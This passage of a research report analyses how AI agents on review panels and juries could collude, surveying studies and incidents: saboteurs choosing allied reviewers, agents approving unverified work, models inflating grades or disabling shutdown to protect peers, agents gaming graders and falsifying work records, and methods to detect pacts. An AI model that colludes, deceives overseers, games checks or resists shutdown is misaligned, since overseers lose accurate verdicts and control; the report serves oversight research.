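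Experimenters would mainly measure how often two agents, A and B, both reject sound work by the third, C. Shared mistakes would account for some of these rejections, so the experimenters would need to compare the rate when A and B can communicate with the rate when they can't. They would also have to check whether the same agent keeps being outvoted, and whether the other two approve each other's faulty work.

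A vote alone doesn't show whether an agent believed its own verdict. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) introduces a method for studying this in Mafia, a game closely related to Werewolves. After each public statement, the system copies the agents' conversations and asks each copy what it thinks of the other players. The questions and answers never enter the real game, so they can't influence it. In a review panel, the same method could show that A privately rated C's work as sound and then voted to reject it. This would be much stronger evidence of collusion than the vote alone, although a model's answer may not reflect what determined its vote.

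The experimenters could then add a reward for outlasting the other agents and raise it in steps. If A and B reject C's sound work at the ordinary error rate until the reward becomes large, the alliances in these games probably depend on the reward. If A and B jointly reject C's sound work more often than that even without a reward, an overseer would have reason to worry about panels in ordinary use.

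## Experiments in which models review and grade one another

Players in an elimination game have to vote someone out. Other experiments give models tasks that an overseer might assign, such as reviewing another model's code, checking its answers or scoring its performance. A model can do these tasks honestly without losing a game, so dishonest judging in them is better evidence of how a panel would behave in ordinary use.

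### Saboteurs that pick their own reviewers

*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (Za, Panos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which AI agents write code and review one another's submissions. The agents had an incentive to get a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later, past the reviewer. The researchers ran the ten-round simulation with 90 random seeds. Six of the seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused and submitted impaired code in at most 10% of attempts.

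The agents could also request a particular reviewer. Saboteurs from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families requested a fellow saboteur 29.2% to 38.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

This preference looks modest, but it matters more when three reviewers vote than when one reviewer decides. Suppose saboteurs approve anything, and the author fills each seat on a panel of three separately. Saboteurs control the verdict when they hold at least two seats:

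| Chance that a seat goes to a saboteur | Saboteurs control a single review | Saboteurs control a panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (random choice) | 20% | 10% |
| 29.2% | 29% | 21% |
| 38.5% | 39% | 33% |

The preference that Za and colleagues measured would therefore double or triple the share of captured panels without adding saboteurs to the population. A majority vote halves the risk from saboteurs if the overseer draws the panel at random, but most of that benefit disappears if authors choose the panel with the stronger preference.

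The comparison with 20% shows that the choices weren't random, but it doesn't show that the saboteurs recognised one another. An author may go back to a reviewer that let its faulty code through last time, or return a favour by choosing whichever agent last chose it. Or all the agents may favour saboteurs because they approve quickly. Za and colleagues write only of "possible selective coordination capabilities".

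Two further comparisons would narrow down the explanations. If honest authors also chose saboteurs more than 20% of the time, the saboteurs would just be popular reviewers. If the preference already appeared in the first round, before anyone had a track record, past approvals couldn't explain it. An overseer who assigns the reviewers doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because all of them depend on authors choosing their own reviewers.

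AI agents already review a great deal of AI-written code, and the choice of coding product often determines which product reviews the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 proposed code changes that AI products both wrote and reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. In the full set, GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the changes it wrote, while other products reviewed nearly all of those written by Cursor and Claude Code.

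These figures don't show that any reviewer was dishonest, and a product isn't the same as a model. Reviewers also weren't obviously lenient towards their own product's work. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58% to 65% more comments per change on their own work, though the differences were statistically small and came mostly from a minority of heavily commented changes.

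### Leniency towards work just written

An agent that votes on its own work may be lenient without any dishonest intent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions both in the conversation where the model had produced them and in a new conversation where the user presented them unchanged.

Models rated their own work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. In one test, a model that had written unsafe code after reading a planted instruction was five times as likely to approve the code in the same conversation. Ratings given in the same conversation were also less informative. In a new conversation, the model rated code that passed its tests above code that failed them in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in the next turn of the same conversation,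 and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code.

Merely telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. The bias towards approval was also much weaker, or absent, when another model had written the work. A copy of the author that is given the code in a new conversation should therefore judge it more strictly than the author would, though the copy may still prefer the familiar style. If a panel of three includes the author, one vote is probably biased towards approval before any coalition forms. An overseer who tests judges on a fixed set of examples can miss this bias, because those examples aren't work that the judges have just produced.

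### Pairs that stop checking each other

Two reviewers can also learn to approve each other's work without reading it. In Cahyono's setting, the rule for accepting work requires a complete log that is too long to send. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study that introduced this setting found that agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models, but never in the first episode.

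Luo and colleagues attribute the change to accurate feedback. After each verdict, an agent learns whether its partner's work was correct and earns 10 points if its verdict matches. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule and rejecting it earns 1.3.

Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without evidence. A penalty for accepting bad work is a poor remedy because bad work is rare. With 87% of the work correct, the penalty for accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than 12 times the gain from a correct verdict, and it would have to rise further as the agents improved.

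Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depend on whether it had the evidence. In episodes where the log couldn't be delivered, both agents accepted 65.0% of the time before training and 1.0% after, and the agents did their own tasks with no detectable loss in performance. When the log did arrive, the trained model accepted work as often as before, so it hadn't learned to reject everything.

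Without such training, agents can keep accepting each other's unverified work after the rewards for doing so stop. When Cahyono told pairs with this habit that the rewards had stopped, they still accepted unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit completely.

Replacing one partner was less effective. With no reward, the newcomer always rejected while the remaining agent kept accepting. When the reward continued, the habit often returned, and for two of the three models it returned faster than it formed between two new agents. With GPT-6-Luna, the habit appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one newcomer, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Newcomers from other model families didn't prevent this.

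These pairs break the overseer's rule, but they don't seem to be protecting each other. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and put faults in one agent's work, the partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work. They had learned that a summary was good enough evidence, and went back to checking when they had the logs.

On a panel of three, the same lesson could still isolate an honest agent. Suppose A and B have learned to approve work unread, while C rejects whatever it can't verify. If 87% of the work is sound, C's votes will look wrong 87% of the time. An overseer who ranks the agents by how often their votes matched the quality of the work would replace C, the only agent that followed the rule.

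### Inflated scores for agents facing shutdown

A judge may also be lenient because it knows what a bad verdict will do to the agent under review. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues asked a model to assess another AI agent at a fictional company. In one task, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers. In another, it graded a year of financial results that showed steady losses. The researchers chose the material so that an honest grade would lead the company to shut the agent down, and nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown.

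The researchers mainly compared how a model graded the same agent under different histories. Company files or the model's own memory described the two as trusted collaborators, partners with a mixed record, or uncooperative. The researchers measured score inflation against a baseline so that ordinary grading mistakes wouldn't count as protection. They also compared grading the model believed was monitored with grading it believed was unobserved, and some models graded accurately only when they believed they were monitored.

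All eight models in the study protected other agents in some way, even those they recognised as uncooperative, and did more for agents with a better history. Their methods differed. GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave misleading assessments most consistently, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

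The most widely reported rates from this study measure behavior other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash's 99.7%, for example, is the rate at which it disabled a trusted agent's shutdown mechanism. A model that would do that won't necessarily falsify a score, so these rates can't be used to estimate the chance of a dishonest verdict.

A later replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. In most scenarios, it again found that models protected an agent more when their history with it was better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran their own unchanged tests on Gemini 3 Flash, so Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

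The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, humans and AI agents were not protected at significantly different rates. This counts against the idea that the models were favoring other AIs. They may have been avoiding harm to any colleague, or may have reproduced a familiar story about loyalty at work.

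Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model faced three kinds of shutdown decision: about itself, about itself when the scenario also mentioned a peer, and about a peer. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Potter's team had found a similar but smaller effect in Gemini 3 Pro, which disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when a peer was present and 1% otherwise.

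All three sets of results show that information about another agent can change how a model handles an evaluation, and that the effect varies greatly between models. The results differ on how general the effect is. Yang sorted the models into three profiles: overriding the instruction, refusing on ethical grounds, and complying fully. Potter and colleagues found some protective behaviour in every model they tested. The two studies share only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of models could account for the difference.

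These findings suggest a different risk for a panel than the elimination games do. If A and B don't want C shut down, they will approve C's faulty work, not reject its sound work. All three agents might then approve everything whenever a rejection could get one of them removed, which would produce wrong verdicts without any coalition against C.

The effect of history could still produce something like a coalition. Suppose A and B have worked well together, but both have a poor record with C. If B and C submit equally bad work, A may inflate B's score more than C's, and B may do the same for A. Over many rounds, C would lose its seat even though neither A nor B had marked C's work unfairly low.

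### Whether the scenario suggests the answer

Critics can object that these models follow cues in the scenario and don't really aim to protect anyone. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier demonstrations of models resisting shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of an assigned goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and businesses rarely use it. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming more than any other factor, to between 74% and 81% in four models.

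Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. This answers the Google DeepMind objection, but a scenario can steer a model without stating a goal. For example, a file recording how much two agents trust each other has no obvious bearing on whether 20 answers are correct, yet a model that finds the file next to a shutdown threshold may infer that it should matter. The possible explanations her team lists include role-play, pattern-matching, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve others.

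Changing one detail at a time is the best way to tell these explanations apart. In *Why did my model do that?*, such tests gave evidence against the idea that the model R1 had deliberately done badly on a mathematics test to preserve itself. The result also held for OpenAI's o3, though with less certainty.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees the same performance data twice, first in the role of the current system facing replacement and then in the role of the candidate that would replace it. A consistent model gives the same recommendation both times, so a reversal reveals bias without researchers having to ask the model about its motives.

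Experimenters could test a panel in a similar way by changing only the consequence of a low score and keeping the work and its author's name fixed. If A's scores rise when the file lists shutdown as the consequence, the prospect of shutdown is influencing the verdict, whatever the reason.

The reason affects what an overseer should do. If judges respond to the mention of shutdown, an overseer can leave it out of the files they read. This would work less well with a judge that tries to protect its colleagues, because the judge might guess that shutdown is the consequence.

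### Traders that fix prices

Experiments with simulated markets provide many examples of models coordinating without being told to. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They were told to maximise profit and could send messages or stay silent. Sellers often used the chat to agree on minimum prices or take turns making the best sale. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct looked on a scale of 0 to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. All 13 models tested are far behind current ones, and an AI judge's rating of chat messages doesn't measure how much prices rose. In the studies Cahyono reviews, models also kept prices high without communicating. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed how much they did so,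 and adding sellers generally reduced the effect.

For a voting panel, the relevant finding is that a shared gain and a way to coordinate can be enough for agents to cooperate, even if no one suggests it. The same has happened outside markets. In *Colosseum* (2026), for instance, agents with a private channel formed coalitions that benefited their members and harmed the team. Luo and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated in an internal OpenAI evaluation worked together to make the scoring system pass unsolvable tasks.

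But sellers who agree on a price don't judge a third agent or give a verdict that can be true or false. A model trained to be honest might find it harder to call good work bad than to agree on a price. The incentives also differ, because a third seller can break a price agreement by undercutting the others, while the third voter on a panel can't change a verdict that the other two have agreed on.

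### From one judge to a majority

Most of these experiments test one judge or one pair, so any conclusion about a majority vote is an inference. Suppose each of three judges, working alone, inflates a failing score to a pass 30% of the time. If they do so independently, a majority passes the failing work 21.6% of the time. If all three inflate the same scores, the figure is 30%. If two of them agree to protect the agent under review, it could be 100%. An overseer can't determine from a single judge's rate which of these applies.

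Judges may also vote differently once they know what the others think, so a judge that is strict alone may not be strict on a panel. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes groups of agents that each recommended a chess move and then voted. About 40% of the honest agents that had disagreed with the majority switched to its move in the vote, as did 39% of those that had recommended the best move. In versions of the game that added an overseer, these shares rose to 71% and 66%.

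A code-review task in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* is the closest experiment to this report's subject. A board of agents votes on whether to merge a code change that contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. The experimenters told some members to get the change approved and gave them a plausible engineering argument for it. These colluders won approval in 316 of 504 attempts (63%). In a pilot, no group without colluders reached a majority for approval. So a coalition of models can get bad code approved by vote, at least when instructed to. The task doesn't show whether a coalition would form unprompted, and no fellow agent stood to lose its place.

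None of the experiments above has three uninstructed agents vote on a fellow agent's work when the correct verdict is known and the agent under review has something at stake. In such an experiment, half of the work would be faulty, and each model would judge every piece twice, once alone and once as a voter. The experimenters would control whether the voters can talk, and would vary the consequence of rejection, the history between A and B, and whether the author chooses its reviewers.

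The possible causes of bad verdicts predict different results:

| Cause | B's faulty work | C's sound work | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to harm a colleague | Approved | Approved | Removing the consequence of rejection |
| A habit of approving work unread | Approved | Approved | Wiping the judges' memories or making checks possible |
| A coalition of A and B | Approved | Rejected | Preventing A and B from coordinating, or removing what they gain |
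| Cues in the scenario | Depends on the cue | Depends on the cue | Rewording the files while keeping the facts the same |

Studies that use only failing work can't separate the first three causes, because all of them lead to approval. Potter's grading tasks have this limitation, and so does any review experiment that plants flaws in every submission. Adding sound work by C is important because neither reluctance to harm nor a habit of approval gives A and B a reason to reject it.

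The experiment would need about 420 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a panel error rate of 21.6% from one of 30%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and separate cases for each condition. Running that many cases on current models is affordable. Current models would be worth including because the peer-preservation results all come from models that their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

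## Simulated societies in which agents sit on juries

Any two agents can control a panel of three. A society that draws a new jury for each case from a hundred agents should be harder to control. Google DeepMind published a test of such juries in December 2026, three months after its case study of a similar society whose agents had no juries and no way to punish anyone.

### A hundred agents without enforcement

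In the case study, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent worked in an isolated environment but could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every proof that the grading program had accepted. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that a fraudulent proof would earn nothing.

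In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems legitimately. One of them then found a flaw in the grading program, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. The cheating agents didn't need to recruit others, because the library published their proofs automatically, and agents that went there to learn good technique learned how to cheat instead.

Most of the agents took no part. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% ignored the rule outright, 5% hesitated and then gave in, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. The agents that gave in had practical reasons. A problem closed as soon as one agent filed an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose all its work to a faster agent that cheated. The agents could also see fraudulent proofs entering the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

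The objectors audited the library, warned other agents, filed bug reports and in some cases stopped working in protest. None of this stopped the cheating. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. As Clark reports, they also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or sanction its author.

The objectors outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14, so they might have won a vote. If the society had drawn juries of five at random from all 100 agents, and all 14 cheats had voted together, the cheats would have held a majority on only 1.9% of the juries. This assumes that the 62 agents who hadn't noticed the fraud would have recognised it when judging a case.

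### The same kind of work with juries

Google DeepMind gave its agents the missing powers in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which it posted on 4 December 2026. As before, 100 agents worked on 71 conjectures in Lean 4, but most agents used the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon models. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, according to EconoTimes.

Without the governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. The share was similar by the end of the case study, where 34 of the 71 accepted proofs (48%) were fraudulent. With the tools, the agents in the tested runs retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

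This is a strong result, but fraud is unusually easy to establish in this kind of work. An agent that suspects a Lean proof can run it and inspect what it really proves, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a piece of code is good enough. The small number of runs per condition also limits what can be concluded from a perfect record. Two hundred runs spread over 37 conditions average five or six each, and a failure that happens in one run out of five would go unseen in five runs about a third of the time.

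When a dishonest coalition made up about half of the society, it took control of the peer juries, which consist of ordinary members, and used them to remove honest agents.

### Why half is the tipping point

Suppose a society has N agents, k of whom are colluders who always vote together, and it draws five jurors at random. The colluders control the jury if they hold at least three seats, which happens with probability

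$$P = \frac{\binom{k}{3}\binom{N-k}{2} + \binom{k}{4}(N-k) + \binom{k}{5}}{\binom{N}{5}}.$$

Here $\binom{k}{3}$ is the number of ways to choose three of the k colluders, and the other brackets are read the same way. Ten colluders out of 100 control 0.7% of juries. Thirty control 15.8% of juries, about half their share of the population, and fifty control exactly half of juries.

The size of the jury matters too:

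| Jurors | 10 colluders of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 21.3% | 50% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15.8% | 50% | 60.6% |
| 9 | 0.04% | 8.9% | 50% | 64.1% |
| 21 | 0% | 1.4% | 50% | 72.2% |

A larger randomly drawn jury usually resembles the population more closely, so it is more likely to have an honest majority if most agents are honest and a dishonest majority if most are colluders. If the population is split evenly, adding jurors makes no difference.

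The final column of the table shows that after a coalition of 50 has expelled ten honest agents, the share of five-member juries it controls rises from 50% to about 61%, although it hasn't gained a member. Ten more expulsions raise the share to 73%, and another ten to 86%. Each captured jury therefore makes the next one easier to capture, unless the coalition is not self-enforcing and its members start expelling one another.

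An even split between colluders and honest agents may slightly favour the coalition when an honest agent is on trial. If the accused can't sit on its own jury, 50 of the 99 eligible agents are colluders, and they control 51% of the juries, compared with 49% when a colluder is on trial.

When a coalition makes up less than half of the society, expulsions can work in the honest agents' favour. A coalition of 40 out of 100 agents controls about 31% of five-member juries. If both sides bring the same number of cases and each jury expels an agent from the side it opposes, the coalition loses members more than twice as fast as the honest agents do. The society then tends to recover.

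That recovery depends on honest agents bringing cases. Suppose 30 colluders do nothing but accuse honest agents, and honest juries dismiss false accusations without punishing the accuser. The coalition then never loses a member, while about one in six of its accusations succeeds at first and a larger share succeed later. After roughly 160 accusations, it would have expelled 40 honest agents and made up half of the remaining society. If honest juries expelled false accusers instead, the coalition would have an 84% chance of losing a member on its first accusation.

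Honest jurors must also be willing to convict. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) found signs of reluctance to remove members from a simulated fishing community whose agents wrote laws, previewed their effects and voted on them. When there were too few fish for everyone, agents readily drafted laws to remove members but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when the preview immediately named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred until a future crisis.

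Those agents were voting to sacrifice a member to save the group, not to punish a cheat, and the jurors at Google DeepMind showed no such hesitation. But even moderate reluctance could sharply reduce convictions. With 30 colluders in a society of 100, a five-member jury convicts a guilty colluder 84% of the time if every honest juror votes to convict. If each honest juror votes to convict only half the time, the rate falls to about 23%.

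*When Reviews Gate Access* gives further evidence that a coalition's size matters. In one set of runs of its simulated conference, agents followed numerical rules instead of using language models, and alliances of different sizes formed within a research area of 100 agents. Members of an alliance of three gained almost nothing over outsiders. Members of an alliance of 20 each had 0.17 more papers accepted per round than they would have had if everyone had been honest. A random reviewer is an ally about 2% of the time for members of the smaller alliance and 19% of the time for members of the larger one, which probably explains most of the difference.

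Large alliances also formed when the researchers didn't fix their size. When nothing limited or detected alliances, the agents ended up with 74 allies each, and the total value of the accepted papers fell by 40%. This shows that a coalition of more than half can grow out of ordinary incentives without anyone planning it. But these agents were programmed to respond to payoffs, so the result doesn't show that language models would do the same.

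### Peer, independent and police juries

Google DeepMind also tested independent juries and designated "police" juries, and both resisted the coalition better than peer juries did. EconoTimes reports this result but not the size of the difference.

If independent jurors come from outside the hundred agents, the coalition's share of the society has no effect on its share of the jury, and expelling honest agents doesn't improve its chances in the next case. The coalition would have to persuade or bribe the jurors.

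A police jury would work differently if the same small group heard every case. Suppose 30 of a society's 100 agents were colluders and it chose five police at random. The coalition would have a 16% chance of controlling the police and therefore every verdict; otherwise it would control none. With a new peer jury for each case, the coalition would control at least one of the first ten juries about 82% of the time. On average, it would control the same share of verdicts under either system, but controlling a single jury can start the cycle of expulsions.

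The advantage of a police jury therefore depends on who appoints it and whether others can expel its members. The police would probably offer little protection if a coalition of half the society elected them. Independent jurors could still share blind spots if they were all copies of one model.

### When the authority itself cheats

An overseer can let one authority judge every case instead of using juries. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared a dishonest authority with rules that several organisations enforce on one another. The researchers work for CoordX and helped design the technology that the study favours, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

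The simulation was a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also assault, threaten and rob one another or burn down buildings. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict, and it committed most of the crimes.

In one study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations, A, B and C. Organisation C, which included the agent Anchor, ran the platform. It blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged every report of a crime. In the dishonest version, the researchers programmed C to cheat rather than leaving the choice to the models. Their code let C's agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed false reports against the agents of A and B.

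Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared this with a shared record that each organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own confirmed a signed entry for the crime. They ran each version five times:

| | Honest central authority | Dishonest central authority | Shared record, with C attempting the same cheats |
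|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes by C's agents | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| False reports upheld | None filed | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

Under the dishonest authority, agents also filed 42 complaints against C's agents, and C upheld none. Fifteen of the complaints came from inside C, because Anchor attacked its colleagues more often than it attacked outsiders.

The shared record's perfect scores follow from its rules, as the researchers acknowledge, and depend on only one organisation cheating. If B and C cheated together, A could still block their forbidden actions. But B could refuse to confirm a real crime by C, and the two could confirm a crime that A never committed. A could show that no entry carried its signature, but this would help only if somebody outside the coalition checked.

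A single organisation could also abuse the rules by refusing everything another organisation tried. The scripted cheats didn't include this. A panel of two non-authors that treats a tie as a rejection has the same weakness, because it blocks bad actions but can also block sound ones. An unjustified refusal would at least be visible, because anyone could check the action against the rules.

The agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the dishonest authority upheld none of them. No agent proposed removing a member of C, even though the rules allowed it. The objectors in Google DeepMind's first society also kept appealing to an authority that didn't help them. Honest agents who have the power to expel a cheat therefore won't necessarily use it, though the agents in the second DeepMind society did so without prompting.

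In another of the four studies, punishment without expulsion hardly affected the main offender, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the punished agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Expulsion works even on an agent that punishment doesn't deter, but it also lets a coalition change the make-up of future juries.

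### Cheating that spreads by example

A coalition of half a society is large, but cheating can spread widely without anyone organising it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming task in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem.

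Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. A jury that retracts a fraudulent proof may therefore also need to remove it from view, though Vaid didn't test this.

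Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. The objectors in the DeepMind case study may have had so little effect partly because the library had already accepted the fraudulent proofs by the time they objected.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. If those shares applied to a society of 100 and all the cheats voted together, the warnings would reduce the share of five-member juries captured by cheats from 15.8% to 1.2%.

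But agents that copy the same cheat aren't necessarily a coalition, since they haven't agreed to protect one another and may still judge honestly. The reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat used the same model as the agents that cheated, so a model's willingness to cheat doesn't make it a lenient judge. That reviewer hadn't cheated, though, and an agent that had might be more lenient. An experimenter could test this by placing agents on juries after they had copied a cheat.

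How far cheating spread also varied by task and model. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, whereas every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. A mixed society might therefore be less likely to reach the tipping point than a society of copies of one model, if some of its models resist imitating cheats.

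### Coordination in a real incident

Agents have also coordinated on a large scale outside experiments designed to study coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident at OpenAI that Luo and colleagues cite. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records.

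OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. A general method for doing this would have helped them all, so they shared a goal and had no reward to split. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

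The incident shows that agents can coordinate in large numbers against an overseer's wishes, but it isn't evidence of collusion in a vote, because no agent voted on another's work. It also doesn't show how readily a typical agent would join a coalition, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that used the message board. The investigators also warn that the AI agents they relied on heavily to analyse the records were often unreliable.

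According to Clark, a group of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had coordinated a few weeks earlier, leaving 18,000 posts on a German wiki to share answers to a web-search task. They too were trying to succeed at their tasks, not to decide a verdict.

In the July incident, the agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work, and they tried to find ways to falsify those records. METR found some falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though all of the falsification was small in scale. Jurors often have to rely on such records, so a coalition that can falsify them could mislead an honest jury even if none of its members sit on it.

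## Tests of methods for detecting coalitions

An overseer can look for a coalition in the agents' votes, their other actions, their messages, and their internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Votes are the easiest of these to get, because every panel produces them, and activations are the hardest, because only someone who runs the model can record them.

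### Joint errors when a partner is on trial

Agents with a pact can make as many joint errors as agents that share a blind spot, but only a pact should make those errors more frequent when one partner stands to gain.

To use this difference, the overseer mixes the real cases with known-answer cases, which here all contain work it already knows is faulty. It puts B's name on a random half of the known-answer cases and the name of an agent with no tie to A or B on the rest. It then compares how often A and B both approve the faulty work in each half. Random assignment makes the two halves about equally difficult and similar in style, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from hard cases or a preference for familiar code.

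Suppose A and B each miss 20% of faults, independently. They then both miss the fault in 4% of the neutral cases. If they also have a pact to approve each other's faulty work, and act on it in one case out of twelve, their joint-error rate rises to 12% when B is on trial. The number of such cases needed to tell 12% from a known baseline of 4% is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96} + 0.842\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88}}{0.12 - 0.04}\right)^2 \approx 55.5,$$

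or 56 cases. The 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an innocent pair to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a guilty one. The formula approximates the count of joint errors with a bell curve, which is slightly optimistic for such rare events. An exact calculation gives 65 cases, with an alarm at six or more joint errors. A pact that operates every time is much easier to catch, because an innocent pair would make joint errors in the first two cases only 0.16% of the time.

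These figures apply to an overseer who already knows the 4% baseline from a long record of neutral cases. An overseer who has to estimate it in the same experiment needs about 142 cases of each kind. The baseline also has to be measured for the specific pair of agents. If A and B are copies that fail together in 12% of neutral cases, a 12% rate when B is on trial is no evidence of a pact.

If B votes on work labelled as its own, its leniency can look like a pact with another agent. Suppose B approves all such work, while A and C each still miss 20% of the faults. A and B will then both miss 20% of the faults without any agreement, but so will B and C. The overseer should therefore suspect a pact between A and B only if B's joint errors with A rise more than its joint errors with C.

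An overseer who checks the count after every case, and stops as soon as it looks suspicious, will accuse innocent pairs more than 5% of the time. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard remedy. In this example, the overseer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each joint error multiplies the score by 0.12/0.04, or 3, and each case without one multiplies it by 0.88/0.96, or about 0.92. If the alarm sounds only when the score reaches 20, an innocent pair with the 4% baseline will set it off at most 5% of the time, however long the overseer keeps checking. If a pair's true rate is 12%, the alarm sounds after about 60 cases on average.

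The test suits a fixed trio better than a large society. A trio has three pairs, and dividing the 5% error allowance among them raises the number of cases needed from 56 to about 75. A society of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and any two agents sit together on a random jury of five once in 495 trials on average. Collecting 56 joint cases for one pair would take nearly 28,000 trials, unless the overseer gave the test cases to that pair directly.

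The overseer also can't choose the suspects from the same votes that will test them. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) documents a mistake of this kind in an analysis of the German wiki where agents had shared answers to a web-search task. The analysis tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than expected by chance. It shuffled the agents' names among the edits many times and compared the results with the real record.

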